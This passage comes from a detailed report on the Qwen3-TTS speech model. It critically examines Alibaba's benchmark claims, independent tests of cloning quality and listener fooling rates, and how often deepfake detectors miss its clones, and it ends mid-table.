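Qwen3-TTS did better in eight of the twelve directions, including all those into English and Korean. Hu and colleagues emphasise Chinese to Korean, where its error rate was about 66% lower than CosyVoice 3's (4.82% against 14.4%). That gap reflects a particular weakness of CosyVoice 3 in this direction, as its error rates were only 5.87% and 7.92% when English and Japanese voices spoke Korean. Chinese to Korean was also the worst direction for the earlier versions that Du and colleagues tested. The 1.5B model had an error rate of 31.6% before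 reinforcement learning, and the 0.5B model 41.0%.

Qwen3-TTS averages 4.42% over all twelve directions, and CosyVoice 3 averages 5.55%. Without Chinese to Korean, the averages are 4.38% and 4.74%, a much smaller difference.

Hu and colleagues present this as a test of whether a model preserves the speaker's identity when the language changes, and they credit Qwen3-TTS with "reduced accent drift". Their table contains only error rates, which measure neither identity nor accent, so a model could get a perfect score by pronouncing every Korean word clearly in the wrong voice.

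### Following instructions

Alibaba tested VoiceDesign and CustomVoice on a benchmark by Huang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *InstructTTSEval*. They collected 2,000 expressive clips from films, television dramas and variety shows, half in English and half in Chinese. Google's Gemini model described each clip, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into looser instructions. This produced three tasks with 1,000 cases each per language:

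- Acoustic-Parameter Specification (APS) lists 12 features, such as pitch, speed, age and emotion.
- Descriptive-Style Directive (DSD) describes the style in ordinary prose and leaves some features open.
- Role-Play (RP) gives only a role or situation, such as a panicked caller describing an accident to the emergency services.

Gemini then classifies the generated speech in each case as fitting the instruction or not, and the score is the percentage of cases that fit. Each pair in the table lists the Chinese score, then the English score, and the last column is the average of all six scores.

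| System | APS | DSD | RP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash (Google) | 88.2 / 92.3 | 90.9 / 93.8 | 77.3 / 80.1 | 87.1 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 89.0 / 87.6 | 90.1 / 86.0 | 75.5 / 67.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-TTS VoiceDesign | 85.2 / 82.9 | 81.1 / 82.4 | 65.1 / 68.4 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-TTS CustomVoice, 25Hz (unreleased) | 83.1 / 79.0 | 75.0 / 82.8 | 63.0 / 69.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-TTS CustomVoice, 12Hz | 83.0 / 77.3 | 77.8 / 77.1 | 61.2 / 63.7 | 73.4 |
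| MiMo-Audio-7B-Instruct | 75.7 / 80.6 | 74.3 / 77.6 | 61.5 / 59.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts (OpenAI) | 54.9 / 76.4 | 52.3 / 74.3 | 46.0 / 54.8 | 59.8 |

VoiceDesign had the best scores of any open model in the comparison. It also beat the commercial service Hume in two of the three English tasks and trailed it by 0.1 points in the third. Alibaba Cloud also says VoiceDesign outperformed MiniMax's voice design model, but the technical report has no scores for the MiniMax model.

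In consecutive sentences, Alibaba Cloud's announcement reports results from two different models under one name. The average error rate of 2.34% for a preset voice comes from the released 12Hz model, but the voice-control score of 75.4% is the average for the unreleased 25Hz model. The CustomVoice model that people can download averages about 73.4% on voice control.

Hu and colleagues also write that Qwen3-TTS was significantly better than GPT-4o-mini-tts on every measure. That is right for Chinese, where the released model led by 28 points on the first task. In English, the lead on that task was 0.9 points. With 1,000 cases and a pass rate of 77%, the standard error of a score is

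√(0.77 × 0.23 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 points

so this difference could easily be chance.

Using Gemini as the judge adds further uncertainty. Huang and colleagues found that its verdicts matched the majority vote of three people in 79% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 87% for the detailed lists but only 71% for role-play. In English, the original film and television clips averaged 84.3, below Gemini Flash's 88.7. Gemini also wrote the first descriptions, so the test may favour Google's speech models. This makes the gap between Alibaba's and Google's scores hard to interpret, although it shouldn't affect the comparison between Qwen3-TTS and OpenAI's model in the same way.

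In role-play, real English clips passed only 67.2% of the time, so VoiceDesign's 68.4% about matches the actors' score. However, Gemini and people disagree most on this task. *MINT-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark in ten languages, concludes that following spoken-style instructions "remains far from solved".

### A preset voice against GPT-4o

The fifth test uses the sentences from the ten-language test, but Qwen3-TTS reads them in its preset voice Aiden instead of cloned voices. The test compares it with GPT-4o-Audio-Preview, a general OpenAI model that can answer in speech, using the voice Ballad.

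The 1.7B CustomVoice model averaged an error rate of 2.34%, compared with 3.02% for GPT-4o. It did better than GPT-4o in seven languages and worse in Italian, Portuguese and French. This matches Alibaba's count, but the Japanese example that Hu and colleagues give, 3.88% against GPT-4o's 5.00%, comes from the unreleased 0.6B model with the 25Hz tokenizer. The released 1.7B model had 4.92%, almost the same as GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues also call GPT-4o's advantage in the other three languages "slight", although its error rate in Portuguese was 1.50%, compared with 2.68% for Qwen3-TTS.

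The smaller CustomVoice model did worse than GPT-4o overall. It averaged 3.14% and led only in Chinese, English and Spanish.

Alibaba reports that Aiden's voice, trained in one language, remains stable across all ten. The intelligibility scores mostly support this, but Aiden seems to be less intelligible in some languages than the Base model reading the same sentences in cloned voices from each language. Aiden's error rate was 2.68% in Portuguese and 4.73% in Russian, compared with 1.53% and 3.21% for the cloned voices. In English, Aiden did slightly better than the clones (0.90% against 0.93%).

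### Long texts

Alibaba tested long speech generation on 100 Chinese and English texts. The set is internal, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Alibaba also used its own recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, to transcribe the speech.

| System | WER, Chinese | WER, English |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs-Audio-v2, in separate chunks | 5.51% | 6.92% |
| VibeVoice | 22.62% | 1.78% |
| VoxCPM | 4.84% | 7.47% |
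| Qwen3-TTS CustomVoice, 25Hz (unreleased) | 1.52% | 1.23% |
| Qwen3-TTS CustomVoice, 12Hz | 2.36% | 2.81% |

The unreleased model had the best results. The released model was much better than all three rivals in Chinese, but in English it made about 58% more errors than Microsoft's VibeVoice.

The technical report gives different error rates for the 25Hz model in its text and its table. The text gives 1.533% for Chinese and 1.571% for English, while the table gives 1.517% and 1.225%. The table may contain a later run, since its figures match those on Qwen's project page, but Alibaba doesn't explain the difference. The gap is trivial in Chinese, but the English error rate is 28% higher in the text than in the table. Either English figure would be the lowest in the test.

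The length of the recordings is also unclear. The texts range from 200 to 2,000 words, or about 80 seconds to 13 minutes of speech at a typical reading speed of 150 words per minute, so many of the recordings must have been far shorter than ten minutes. Yet Hu and colleagues describe the test as covering speech of more than ten minutes, and Alibaba Cloud advertises the 12Hz scores as results for "continuous 10-minute synthesis". Alibaba publishes no separate score for the longest recordings.

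Separate scores by length would be useful because errors can increase as texts get longer. Tongyi Lab grouped its own long texts by length and had the 1.7B Base model read each in one pass. In English, the error rate was 3.04% for texts of about 250 words, 4.25% for 345 words and 6.57% for 450 words. In Chinese, it rose from 0.34% for about 500 characters to 5.79% for 735. Part of this rise may come from Qwen's usual limit of 2,048 tokens, which stops the model after 164 seconds. The longest texts take around 160 seconds to read, so if Tongyi Lab kept that limit, some readings could have been cut off, and every missing word would have counted as an error.

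Alibaba's explanations for the two tokenizers' results are inconsistent. The 12Hz models made fewer errors on the short Seed-TTS clips, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the lower frame rate making long-term dependencies easier to learn. That should help most with long texts, but the 25Hz model did better on those. They suggest that its more semantic codes keep the speech stable. Both explanations are guesses, since Alibaba reports no experiment that changes only the frame rate or only the type of code.

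### Why these scores no longer separate good systems

Du and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Seed-TTS left little room for improvement because many models scored nearly the same. In *Iterate to Differentiate*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how close the scores were by running 11 open models, including Qwen3-TTS, on the Chinese Seed-TTS samples. The models' error rates had a standard deviation of only 0.64 percentage points. For speaker similarity it was 0.038, or 0.015 without the weakest model. When error rates are this close, a speech recogniser's mistakes can change the ranking.

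Trained listeners then rated some of the clips for accuracy, likeness to the speaker and naturalness. Shen and colleagues compared the models' ranking by these ratings with their ranking by the automatic scores, using a rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Automatic score | What listeners rated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
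| Speaker similarity | Likeness to the speaker | 0.68 |
| Error rate | Accuracy of the words | 0.51 |
| UTMOSv2 | Naturalness | 0.12 |
| DNSMOS | Naturalness | 0.09 |

UTMOSv2 and DNSMOS, which predict listeners' ratings, were almost useless for ranking good systems. Error rate and similarity did better but still only partly matched listeners' judgments. With just 11 models, the correlations are rough estimates.

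Listeners can prefer a model with a higher error rate. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a paper on a speech model from the French company Mistral, compares two ElevenLabs models. Flash v2.5 had a lower error rate than v3 on Seed-TTS (0.86% versus 1.26%) and did better on most other automatic measures, but human listeners preferred v3, especially when the task involved emotion.

Tongyi Lab reports a similar conflict from its own training. Pushing the error rate lower "consistently" made the speech less natural and expressive, so the lab didn't aim for the lowest possible score. It publishes no figures for this, and it has a motive to play down error rates, since its new model had a higher one on Seed-TTS than Qwen3-TTS. But the claim fits the ElevenLabs example. Alibaba's 1.24% error rate is good evidence that Qwen3-TTS reads short English sentences correctly, but weak evidence that people would enjoy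 listening to it.

Tongyi Lab measured the speaker similarity of several systems with two networks, WavLM and ERes2Net, and found that the two often produced different rankings. On the Chinese samples, VoxCPM2's clones scored 0.795 with WavLM, and real second recordings of the speakers scored 0.755. With ERes2Net, the clones scored 0.756 and the real recordings 0.775. Whether a clone scores as "closer than the real person" can therefore depend on which network is used.

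A clone can score higher than a genuine recording because the score measures similarity to the reference clip. If the model copies the clip's microphone, room and mood as well as the voice, the clone may match the clip better than another recording of the same person does.

To tell good systems apart again, Shen and colleagues had each model clone its own output for ten rounds, using each clone as the reference recording for the next, so that small faults built up. By the tenth round, the standard deviation of the error rates grew from 0.64 to 17.62 percentage points. The rank correlations between the automatic scores and listeners' ratings of those later clips all exceeded 0.8.

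## How did it do in tests by outside researchers?

Outside researchers have confirmed that Qwen3-TTS makes few reading errors. Their results on how closely its clones resemble a speaker are less favourable than Alibaba's. One public leaderboard ranks an entry called "Qwen3 TTS" near the bottom. In the most detailed study, from October 2026, listeners mistook Qwen3-TTS clones for real recordings much more often than clones from three older models, but they still picked out the real recording most of the time.

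### Alibaba's cloning test, repeated

A test score depends on the software, settings and speech recogniser as well as the model, so *SURE-EVAL* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026) fixed those three in advance. It ran six open models on Seed-TTS, the test set behind Alibaba's headline error rates, using the same graphics card, an RTX 4090, and the same scoring programs for each. It tested the 1.7B Base version of Qwen3-TTS with both of its cloning methods, embedding-only and in-context.

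Each pair in the table lists the Chinese result, then the English one. The two similarity columns use different networks to compare the voices.

| System | Error rate | Similarity, WavLM | Similarity, ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, embedding only | 0.87 / 0.92% | 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3-TTS, in-context | 1.03 / 1.11% | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| VoxCPM2 | 0.98 / 1.24% | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
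| dots.tts | 1.04 / 1.11% | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| IndexTTS2 | 1.09 / 1.18% | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| CosyVoice 3, 0.5B | 1.19 / 1.53% | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0.87 / 0.80 |
| F5-TTS | 1.54 / 1.31% | 0.78 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

Alibaba reported error rates of 0.77% in Chinese and 1.24% in English. Peng and colleagues compare these with their embedding-only results, which are 0.10 percentage points higher in Chinese and 0.32 lower in English. They call the embedding-only method the default, but Qwen's own software defaults to in-context cloning. If Alibaba used in-context cloning in its tests, the right comparison is with Peng and colleagues' in-context results, which are 1.03% in Chinese (0.26 points higher than Alibaba's) and 1.11% in English (0.13 points lower).

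Either way, the model gets about one word or character in 100 wrong, as Alibaba said. The lower English error rates are probably partly due to the scoring rules, because F5-TTS and dots.tts also did better in English here than in their own papers.

Qwen3-TTS also beat CosyVoice 3 in Chinese, whereas CosyVoice 3 ranked ahead in Alibaba's table. The results don't conflict, because Alibaba's 0.71% figure is for a larger version of CosyVoice 3 than the one Peng and colleagues ran.

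The researchers also reported similarity scores, which Alibaba had not published for this test set. The 1.7B model beat MiniMax and ElevenLabs on similarity in Alibaba's ten-language test, but it did not lead the open models here. Measured with WavLM, one of three networks the researchers used, its in-context clones came third in English but behind all five rivals in Chinese. Its embedding-only clones scored lowest or tied for lowest in both languages with all three networks.

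Three programs that predict listeners' ratings ranked one or the other Qwen3-TTS method first in both languages. This is weak evidence of quality, because Shen and colleagues found that such programs' rankings of good systems agreed little with listeners' rankings.

The researchers also asked a coding agent to install each model without special guidance. The agent succeeded with Qwen3-TTS on the first attempt but failed with CosyVoice 3 and dots.tts.

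### Can listeners tell the clones from real speech?

Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, looked beyond short, clearly read sentences. They compared the 1.7B Base model with three other open cloning models: XTTS-v2 from 2023, F5-TTS from 2024 and Chatterbox from 2025. Since they used both of Qwen's cloning methods, there were five settings in total. Each cloned voices from about an hour of speech from each of four English collections:

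- LibriSpeech: people reading audiobooks
- AMI: spontaneous talk in meetings, recorded from a distance
- IEMOCAP: actors performing emotional dialogues
- ATCO2: noisy radio traffic between pilots and air traffic controllers.

In the main tests, the voice came from one recording and the text from another. This matches normal use and prevents a model from copying how the speaker said the same sentence.

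Three people then compared clones with real recordings from the meetings. In each round, they heard a real recording and a clone with the same words, in random order, and chose the one they thought was real. They could replay both as often as they liked. The "fooling rate" is the share of rounds in which they chose the clone. The study used about 100 pairs for each setting.

| System | Fooling rate |
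|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, embedding only | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-TTS, in-context | 27.0% |
| Chatterbox | 9.0% |
| XTTS-v2 | 6.0% |
| F5-TTS | 1.0% |

A rate of 50% would mean that the listeners couldn't tell the clones from the recordings, since guessing picks the clone half the time. A higher rate would mean that the clones sounded more real than the recordings.

The rates therefore understate how often the listeners were unsure. Suppose that a listener either recognises the clone or guesses. If k is the share of clones recognised, then

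fooling rate = (1 − k) / 2, so k = 1 − 2 × fooling rate

For the embedding-only clones, k is 1 − 0.712, or about 29%. On this simple model, the listeners recognised that share of the clones and guessed in the other 71% of rounds. k is 46% for the in-context clones and 82% for Chatterbox.

#### What three listeners can show

With 100 rounds, the standard error of the in-context result is

√(0.27 × 0.73 / 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

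The 18-point lead over Chatterbox is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 8.6-point gap between Qwen's two methods is only 1.3 times its standard error, and Baroudi and colleagues accept that their panel is too small to show which method is more convincing.

These calculations assume that every round was independent, but all the votes came from three people at one workplace. One unusually sharp listener could lower every rate. That matters less when comparing systems, because the same people judged them all. The test is therefore fair evidence that Qwen3-TTS was more convincing than these three rivals on meeting speech. It can't show what share of the public the clones would fool, or how convincing they are in other languages.

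The setting also made the task easier than it would be in daily life. A person who gets a phone call from a cloned voice has no real recording of the same sentence to compare it with. The meeting clips also averaged 84 words, or about half a minute of speech, which gave listeners plenty of time to notice a fault.

All three listeners said that background and channel sounds gave the clones away. For example, only the real recordings had other people talking behind the speaker. Two listeners mentioned missing breaths and microphone noise. A listener could therefore reject a clone for lacking room sounds, even if its voice was perfect. All three also noticed that real speakers sped up, slowed down and followed the punctuation, while the clones usually kept a steady pace.

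The result is of limited use for judging Qwen3-TTS against current models, because the newest rival tested, Chatterbox, came out eight months before it, and the study includes none of the stronger open models that Peng and colleagues tested. F5-TTS may also have performed below its usual level. It had by far the lowest intelligibility score on audiobook speech, but it misread only 1.31% of English words in *SURE-EVAL*. The *SURE-EVAL* sentences were shorter, so the length of the audiobook texts may have lowered its score.

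#### An AI model as the judge

To cover the other three collections at lower cost, the researchers gave the same kind of task to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It mistook clones for real speech less often than the listeners did. On the meetings, it labeled 12% of the in-context clones and 11% of the embedding-only clones as real, about the same as for Chatterbox (11%). On the other collections, the rates for Qwen3-TTS ranged from 3% to 15%. Of the systems tested on audiobooks, XTTS-v2 had the highest rate, at 26%.

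Gemini is a poor substitute for a human listener here. It mistook at most 16.7% of the clones that had fooled a person for real speech. Its verdicts also depended on the order of the clips, and swapping them changed the verdict on 43% of pairs for XTTS-v2 on audiobooks. The published rates use only the order with the real clip first, so they are all too low if Gemini tends to call the second clip fake.

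### Does the kind of speech matter more than the model?

Baroudi and colleagues also compared each clone with the real recording on 18 automatic measures of the voice, timing, pitch and intelligibility. They kept the 13 that best matched listeners' choices in a separate session, though this selection rested on only four data points. They converted each measure to an agreement A between 0 and 1, where 1 means that clone and recording match within a set tolerance, and then to

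r = 1 − (1 − A)²

The researchers averaged r within each of the four categories, put each average through the same formula again, and took the mean of the four results as the overall score out of 100. For example, if every measure had an agreement of 0.1, r would be 0.19, the second step would give 0.34, and the overall score would be 34. Qwen3-TTS averaged about 34, so its clones were usually well outside the tolerances.

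| System | Audiobooks | Meetings | Acted emotion | Air traffic radio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, embedding only | 47.9 | 36.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-TTS, in-context | 49.8 | 36.0 | 28.0 | 19.8 | 33.4 |
| Chatterbox | 51.9 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| XTTS-v2 | 47.4 | 40.9 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 28.2 |
| F5-TTS | 20.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 18.5 | 21.1 |

The kind of speech accounts for 63% of the variance in these scores and the choice of system for 15%. The rest comes from particular combinations of the two, such as XTTS-v2 doing well on meetings and badly on acted emotion. Qwen3-TTS scored less than half as high on air traffic radio as on audiobooks. The researchers conclude that a short test on the intended kind of speech is more useful than switching models.

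That conclusion holds for the automatic scores but may not hold for human listeners. People judged the clones only in the meetings collection, where the fooling rate ranged from 1% to 35.6% depending on the system. Without listening tests on the other three collections, there is no comparable figure for how much the kind of speech matters to people.

Qwen3-TTS did best on intelligibility and pitch. One of its two methods had the highest pitch score on all four collections and the highest intelligibility score on three, which is consistent with Alibaba's low error rates. Its main weakness was timing, where Chatterbox and XTTS-v2 came closer to the real speech on three of the four collections.

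The study also gives a reason not to rely on speaker similarity. On the meetings, F5-TTS's voices were the most similar to the original speakers' but fooled listeners least. Across the five settings, the fooling rate had a rank correlation of −0.70 with voice similarity and 0.90 with intelligibility, though both figures are rough because they come from only five data points. Shen and colleagues found a positive correlation for similarity, but they had asked listeners whether a clone resembled the speaker, and a clone can do that and still sound artificial.

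### Which cloning method works better?

Qwen warns that quality may drop when the model gets only the embedding. Both outside studies support this for the sound of the voice when the reference recording is clean. In *SURE-EVAL*, similarity in English was 0.61 with the embedding alone and 0.71 with in-context cloning. On audiobooks, Baroudi and colleagues gave the in-context clones 80.2 out of 100 for voice and the embedding-only clones 61.5. On meeting recordings, the scores were 52.2 and 43.6.

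The advantage disappeared with worse or shorter recordings. The embedding-only clones scored slightly higher for voice on air traffic radio (34.4 against 31.6) and on the short clips of acted emotion (34.5 against 32.9).

Alibaba also says that in-context cloning better preserves the way a person speaks, but the embedding scored 2.6 to 11.3 points higher on timing across all four collections. This could be because in-context cloning copies the pace of the reference recording, while the test compares the clone with how the speaker said a different sentence. A faithful copy of a slow, hesitant clip would lose points if the person said the other sentence quickly.

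The timing score is also crude, because it apparently used only the two measures left after selection, the length of the clip and the share of it that contains speech. Neither shows whether the pauses fall in the right places. The two methods had almost the same average pitch score, 18.1 for in-context cloning and 18.4 for the embedding. The results therefore cast doubt on Alibaba's claim but don't refute it.

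In-context cloning also misread slightly more words in *SURE-EVAL*, perhaps because it copies unclear pronunciation from the reference recording. Baroudi and colleagues recommend in-context cloning for clean recordings with a checked transcript of more than ten words. They recommend the embedding for short, noisy or untranscribed recordings, and where timing matters most.

### What one wrong word in the transcript does

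To measure how transcript errors affect in-context cloning, the researchers changed one word in the middle of the reference transcript and left the audio alone. They altered the word slightly in one version and replaced it with an unrelated word in the other.

The researchers timed the clips to look for hallucinations, meaning repeated, skipped or invented words. A program flagged any clip that lasted more than one second per word of text or more than 1.5 times as long as the real recording.

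| Transcript | Clips flagged |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1% |
| One word slightly altered | 9.0% |
| One word replaced | 14.4% |

Short transcripts caused nearly all of the increase. When a word was replaced, the rate rose from 0.8% to 21.2% on acted emotion and from 1.6% to 15.2% on air traffic radio. Transcripts in those two sets averaged 11 or 12 words. The rate stayed below 1.5% on audiobooks and meetings, which had much longer transcripts. The program flagged 65% of clips with three-word transcripts, but under 20% of clips with transcripts longer than eight words.

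This matters because Alibaba advertises cloning from three seconds of audio, enough for only seven or eight words at a normal reading speed. If a user has software transcribe such a clip and doesn't check the transcript, it could easily contain an error.

#### Where the wrong word goes

The researchers also transcribed the clones and found that the model had spoken the replacement word in 7.0% of them. They had put the word in the middle of the transcript, but in 96.6% of these cases it came in the first third of the new speech, and in 57% it was the first word.

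They attribute this to how in-context cloning joins the transcript to the new text. In the earlier example, the recording says "Good morning, everyone" and the new text is "The train leaves at nine." If the transcript wrongly says "Good window, everyone", nothing in the audio matches "window", so the model may treat the word as unread and say "Window" before the new sentence. With a longer transcript, the model can still track its position in the text from the other words, which match the audio.

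The position of the stray words fits this explanation well, but the explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers inferred it from the model's output without examining its internal workings.

#### How reliable is the timing rule?

Two of the researchers checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips from all the systems. They found hallucinations in 54 of the flagged clips and three of the unflagged ones. The other 46 flags were false alarms, which can happen when a clone merely speaks slowly. From these figures, the researchers calculate that the rule catches 54 of 57 hallucinations, or 94.7%, and that it overestimates how often the systems hallucinate.

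However, that sample was half flagged, while in the full data nearly all clips are unflagged. If the checked clips were typical, the numbers for 1,000 clips would be:

| | Flagged | Real hallucinations among them | Hallucinations missed | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 11 | 6 | 30 | 3.6% |
| One word replaced | 144 | 78 | 26 | 10.4% |

By this estimate, a wrong word roughly triples the number of hallucinations, compared with a thirteenfold rise going by the flagged rate. The figure for missed cases comes from only three clips and could be well off, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though wrong words clearly do lead to more hallucinations.

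The same caution applies to comparing the two cloning methods. In the main test, the program flagged 4.1% of in-context clones and 2.5% of embedding-only clones. In the wrong-word test, the figure for correct transcripts was 1.1%, and the paper doesn't explain why the in-context figure in the main test was higher.

### Did a standard detector catch the clones?

Baroudi and colleagues also ran the clones through AASIST, a small network that classifies speech as real or fake. They used a freely available version trained on a 2019 collection of fakes, without adapting it. The table shows how often it flagged clones and how often it flagged real speech, since a useful detector has to flag clones more often. Each figure covers 100 clips.

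| Type of speech | Real recordings flagged | Qwen3-TTS, in-context | Qwen3-TTS, embedding only | XTTS-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 19% | 39% | 6% | 86% |
| Meetings | 17% | 13% | 1% | 89% |
| Acted emotion | 14% | 10% | 8% | 91% |
| Air traffic radio | 99% | 92% | 87% | 91% |

The detector flagged clones more often than real speech in only one of the eight results for Qwen3-TTS, the one for in-context clones of audiobook readers, and it still missed 61% of those clones. In the meetings test, it flagged one embedding-only clone in 100 but 17 of the real recordings.

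On air traffic radio, the detector classified almost everything as fake, including 99% of the real transmissions. The researchers blame the narrow, noisy radio channel, which sounds very different from the studio recordings the detector learned to accept as real. They consider this the most serious failure because a fake controller's voice on a live frequency could endanger aircraft.

The detector easily caught XTTS-v2's clones in the other three collections, and that model's clones rarely fooled people either. F5-TTS fooled listeners even less often, but the detector caught only 36% of its meeting clones. Whether a clone fools people is therefore a poor guide to whether software will catch it. The test used one old detector at its standard setting, so the results do not show that better detectors would also fail.

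### How do its preset voices compare?

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested the 1.7B CustomVoice model with the English preset voice Ryan. The researchers work at Hume AI, which sells competing speech models. They collected 785,679 ratings of 31 text-to-speech setups. At least three people rated each clip, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced it.

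The tests cover seven areas, including acting, expressiveness, accuracy on difficult content such as drug names, and whether the voice stays the same under strain. Ayllon and colleagues list scores only for the five best setups in each area, and their discussion of the leaders doesn't mention Qwen3-TTS. The top five for voice consistency were Fish Audio S2, Cartesia Sonic 3.5, Kokoro-82M and two OpenAI models, which scored from 3.46 to 3.53.

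Hume AI's announcement, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, uses a Qwen3-TTS clip as its example of a badly told joke. Raters gave it 2.67 for being funny, 1.00 for the intonation of the punchline and 1.00 for voice quality, an average of 1.56. Gemini 3.1 Flash averaged 3.80. Hume AI picked the clip to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't measure the model's usual quality, but it shows that a preset voice can fail badly at comic delivery, which Alibaba's error rates would not reveal.

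#### Blind votes

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* is the largest public comparison that lists Qwen3-TTS. Listeners hear two synthetic clips of the same text and choose the more natural one without seeing the models' names. According to the company's *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, most of the published ratings come from a paid panel, and the English panel consists of native speakers in the United States and Britain.

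The votes determine an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In summer 2026, "Qwen3 TTS" ranked 81st of 92 entries, with a rating of 915, plus or minus 14 points. The last column shows the formula's results for some of the other entries.

| Entry | Rank | Rating | Expected share of votes against "Qwen3 TTS" |
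|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Audio S2 Pro, the best open model | 20 | 1,123 | 77% |
| Kokoro 82M | 48 | 1,055 | 69% |
| Chatterbox | 69 | 1,012 | 64% |
| VibeVoice 1.5B | 75 | 967 | 57% |
| Qwen3 TTS Flash, Alibaba's online service from 2025 | 79 | 933 | 53% |
| XTTS v2 | 82 | 914 | 50% |

This is a poor result given Alibaba's benchmark scores. Kokoro has only 82 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the larger Qwen3-TTS models.

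However, the entry has no release date, so it may not refer to the models released in January. It also has no price, which would fit an open model, since the leaderboard normally gives prices only for paid services. In *TTS doesn't suck anymore*, a developer who uses Qwen3-TTS notes that it is missing from the leaderboard's list of open models and that it is unclear which models the two Qwen3 entries represent. The developer rates Qwen3-TTS highly because it avoids the squeaks, dropouts and odd pacing that other open models produced in longer texts.

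The choice of voices could also have affected the ranking. The arena normally uses a model's own voices, up to two for each combination of accent (American or British) and gender. Qwen3-TTS has only two native English presets, both male. If a model has no suitable voices, Artificial Analysis clones the voices of professional actors. A low rating could therefore reflect unpopular preset voices, weak cloning or unnatural speech in general.

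The arena results also conflict with those of the listening test by Baroudi and colleagues, where Qwen3-TTS was far more convincing than both XTTS-v2 and Chatterbox. The arena compares synthetic clips with each other for naturalness, while the listening test compared clones of meeting speakers with real recordings. The arena has many more votes and is more relevant to choosing a narrator, provided the entry is the right model, but the listening test is more relevant to whether a clone could pass for a real person.

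*Bagpiper* (2026), a paper on a rival audio model, compares that model with Qwen3-TTS on audiobook texts, using Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o as judges instead of people. Gemini rated the rival's speech better overall in 71.3% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 57.5%. For naturalness and rhythm, the figures were 72.0% and 48.7%, so the two judges disagreed about which model was better. These results need caution because the rival's developers ran the test, and because Ayllon and colleagues found that AI judges match people poorly when a question has no clear right answer. On expressive speech, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.47, and it fell to 0.25 when they removed tasks where the text or instructions revealed the intended emotion.

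## Can its clones be told from real speech by detectors?

Freely available detectors do badly on Qwen3-TTS. In a benchmark of nine detectors, even the best missed about a quarter of its clones, and the worst did barely better than guessing. A commercial detector did far better, but the company that sells it ran the test. People are not a reliable backup, since listeners in a large 2026 study mistook more than a third of real recordings for fakes.

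### How a detector works

A deepfake-audio detector is a neural network trained on recordings labelled as real or fake. It extracts features from a clip and combines them into one score, and a higher score means the clip is more likely to be fake. The user sets a threshold, and the software flags every clip that scores above it.

Detectors differ mainly in where their features come from. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors of four kinds. Five build on networks that had already learned the general patterns of speech from large collections of recordings, including WavLM, which Alibaba also used as the teacher for its 12Hz tokenizer. RawNet2 looks for short patterns directly in the sound wave. AASIST and RawGAT-ST add a stage that relates features at different frequencies and moments to each other. SQ-LLM, a language model derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, receives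 the clip and an instruction to determine whether the speech is real.

#### What an equal error rate means

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. If τ is the threshold, then

miss rate = share of fakes that score below τ

false alarm rate = share of real clips that score τ or higher

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real clips flagged as fake. With 300 fakes and 300 real clips, an EER of 26% means the detector misses 78 fakes and flags 78 real clips as fake. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. A detector with an EER above 50% tends to score fakes as more real than real speech.

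The EER makes detectors easy to compare, but it slightly overstates how well they work in practice. The tester sets the threshold using the correct answers, whereas a user has to choose one in advance. A detector that works well at one threshold may therefore do much worse at its standard one.

#### Why older detectors miss new fakes

A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data. A faint buzz from one decoder, for example, helps identify fakes only if they come from similar decoders. A newer model may leave weaker traces, or different ones that the detector wasn't trained on. The detector may also have learned to recognise the microphones and rooms in its training data instead of signs of synthesis.

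*Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that three detectors had equal error rates (EERs) of 0.83% to 1.14% on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of older fakes. Their EERs were 34% to 54% on recent fakes of Brazilian politicians, some of which were only partly synthetic.

The way Alibaba trained its tokenizer may make detection even harder. It trained the tokenizer against a discriminator, a network with much the same job as a detector, and this removed some of the differences that such a network can find. This can't be the whole explanation, because many speech models are trained this way and detectors still easily identify speech from some of them.

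### Nine detectors on RVCBench

RVCBench tests how 18 open voice-cloning models perform under difficult conditions, such as noisy reference recordings or unusual texts. Its 14,370 test items cover 204 speakers and come from eight public sources.

For the detection test, Jin and colleagues took 300 real clips of ten speakers from VCTK, a collection of recordings of people reading English sentences. Each model produced 300 cloned clips of the same ten speakers. In 100 of these, the cloned voice read VCTK sentences, and in the other 200 it read scripts from fraudulent phone calls.

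The table shows the EERs for Qwen3-TTS, the older XTTS-v2 and OZSpeech, the easiest of the 18 to catch.

| Detector | Qwen3-TTS | XTTS-v2 | OZSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECAPA | 25.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
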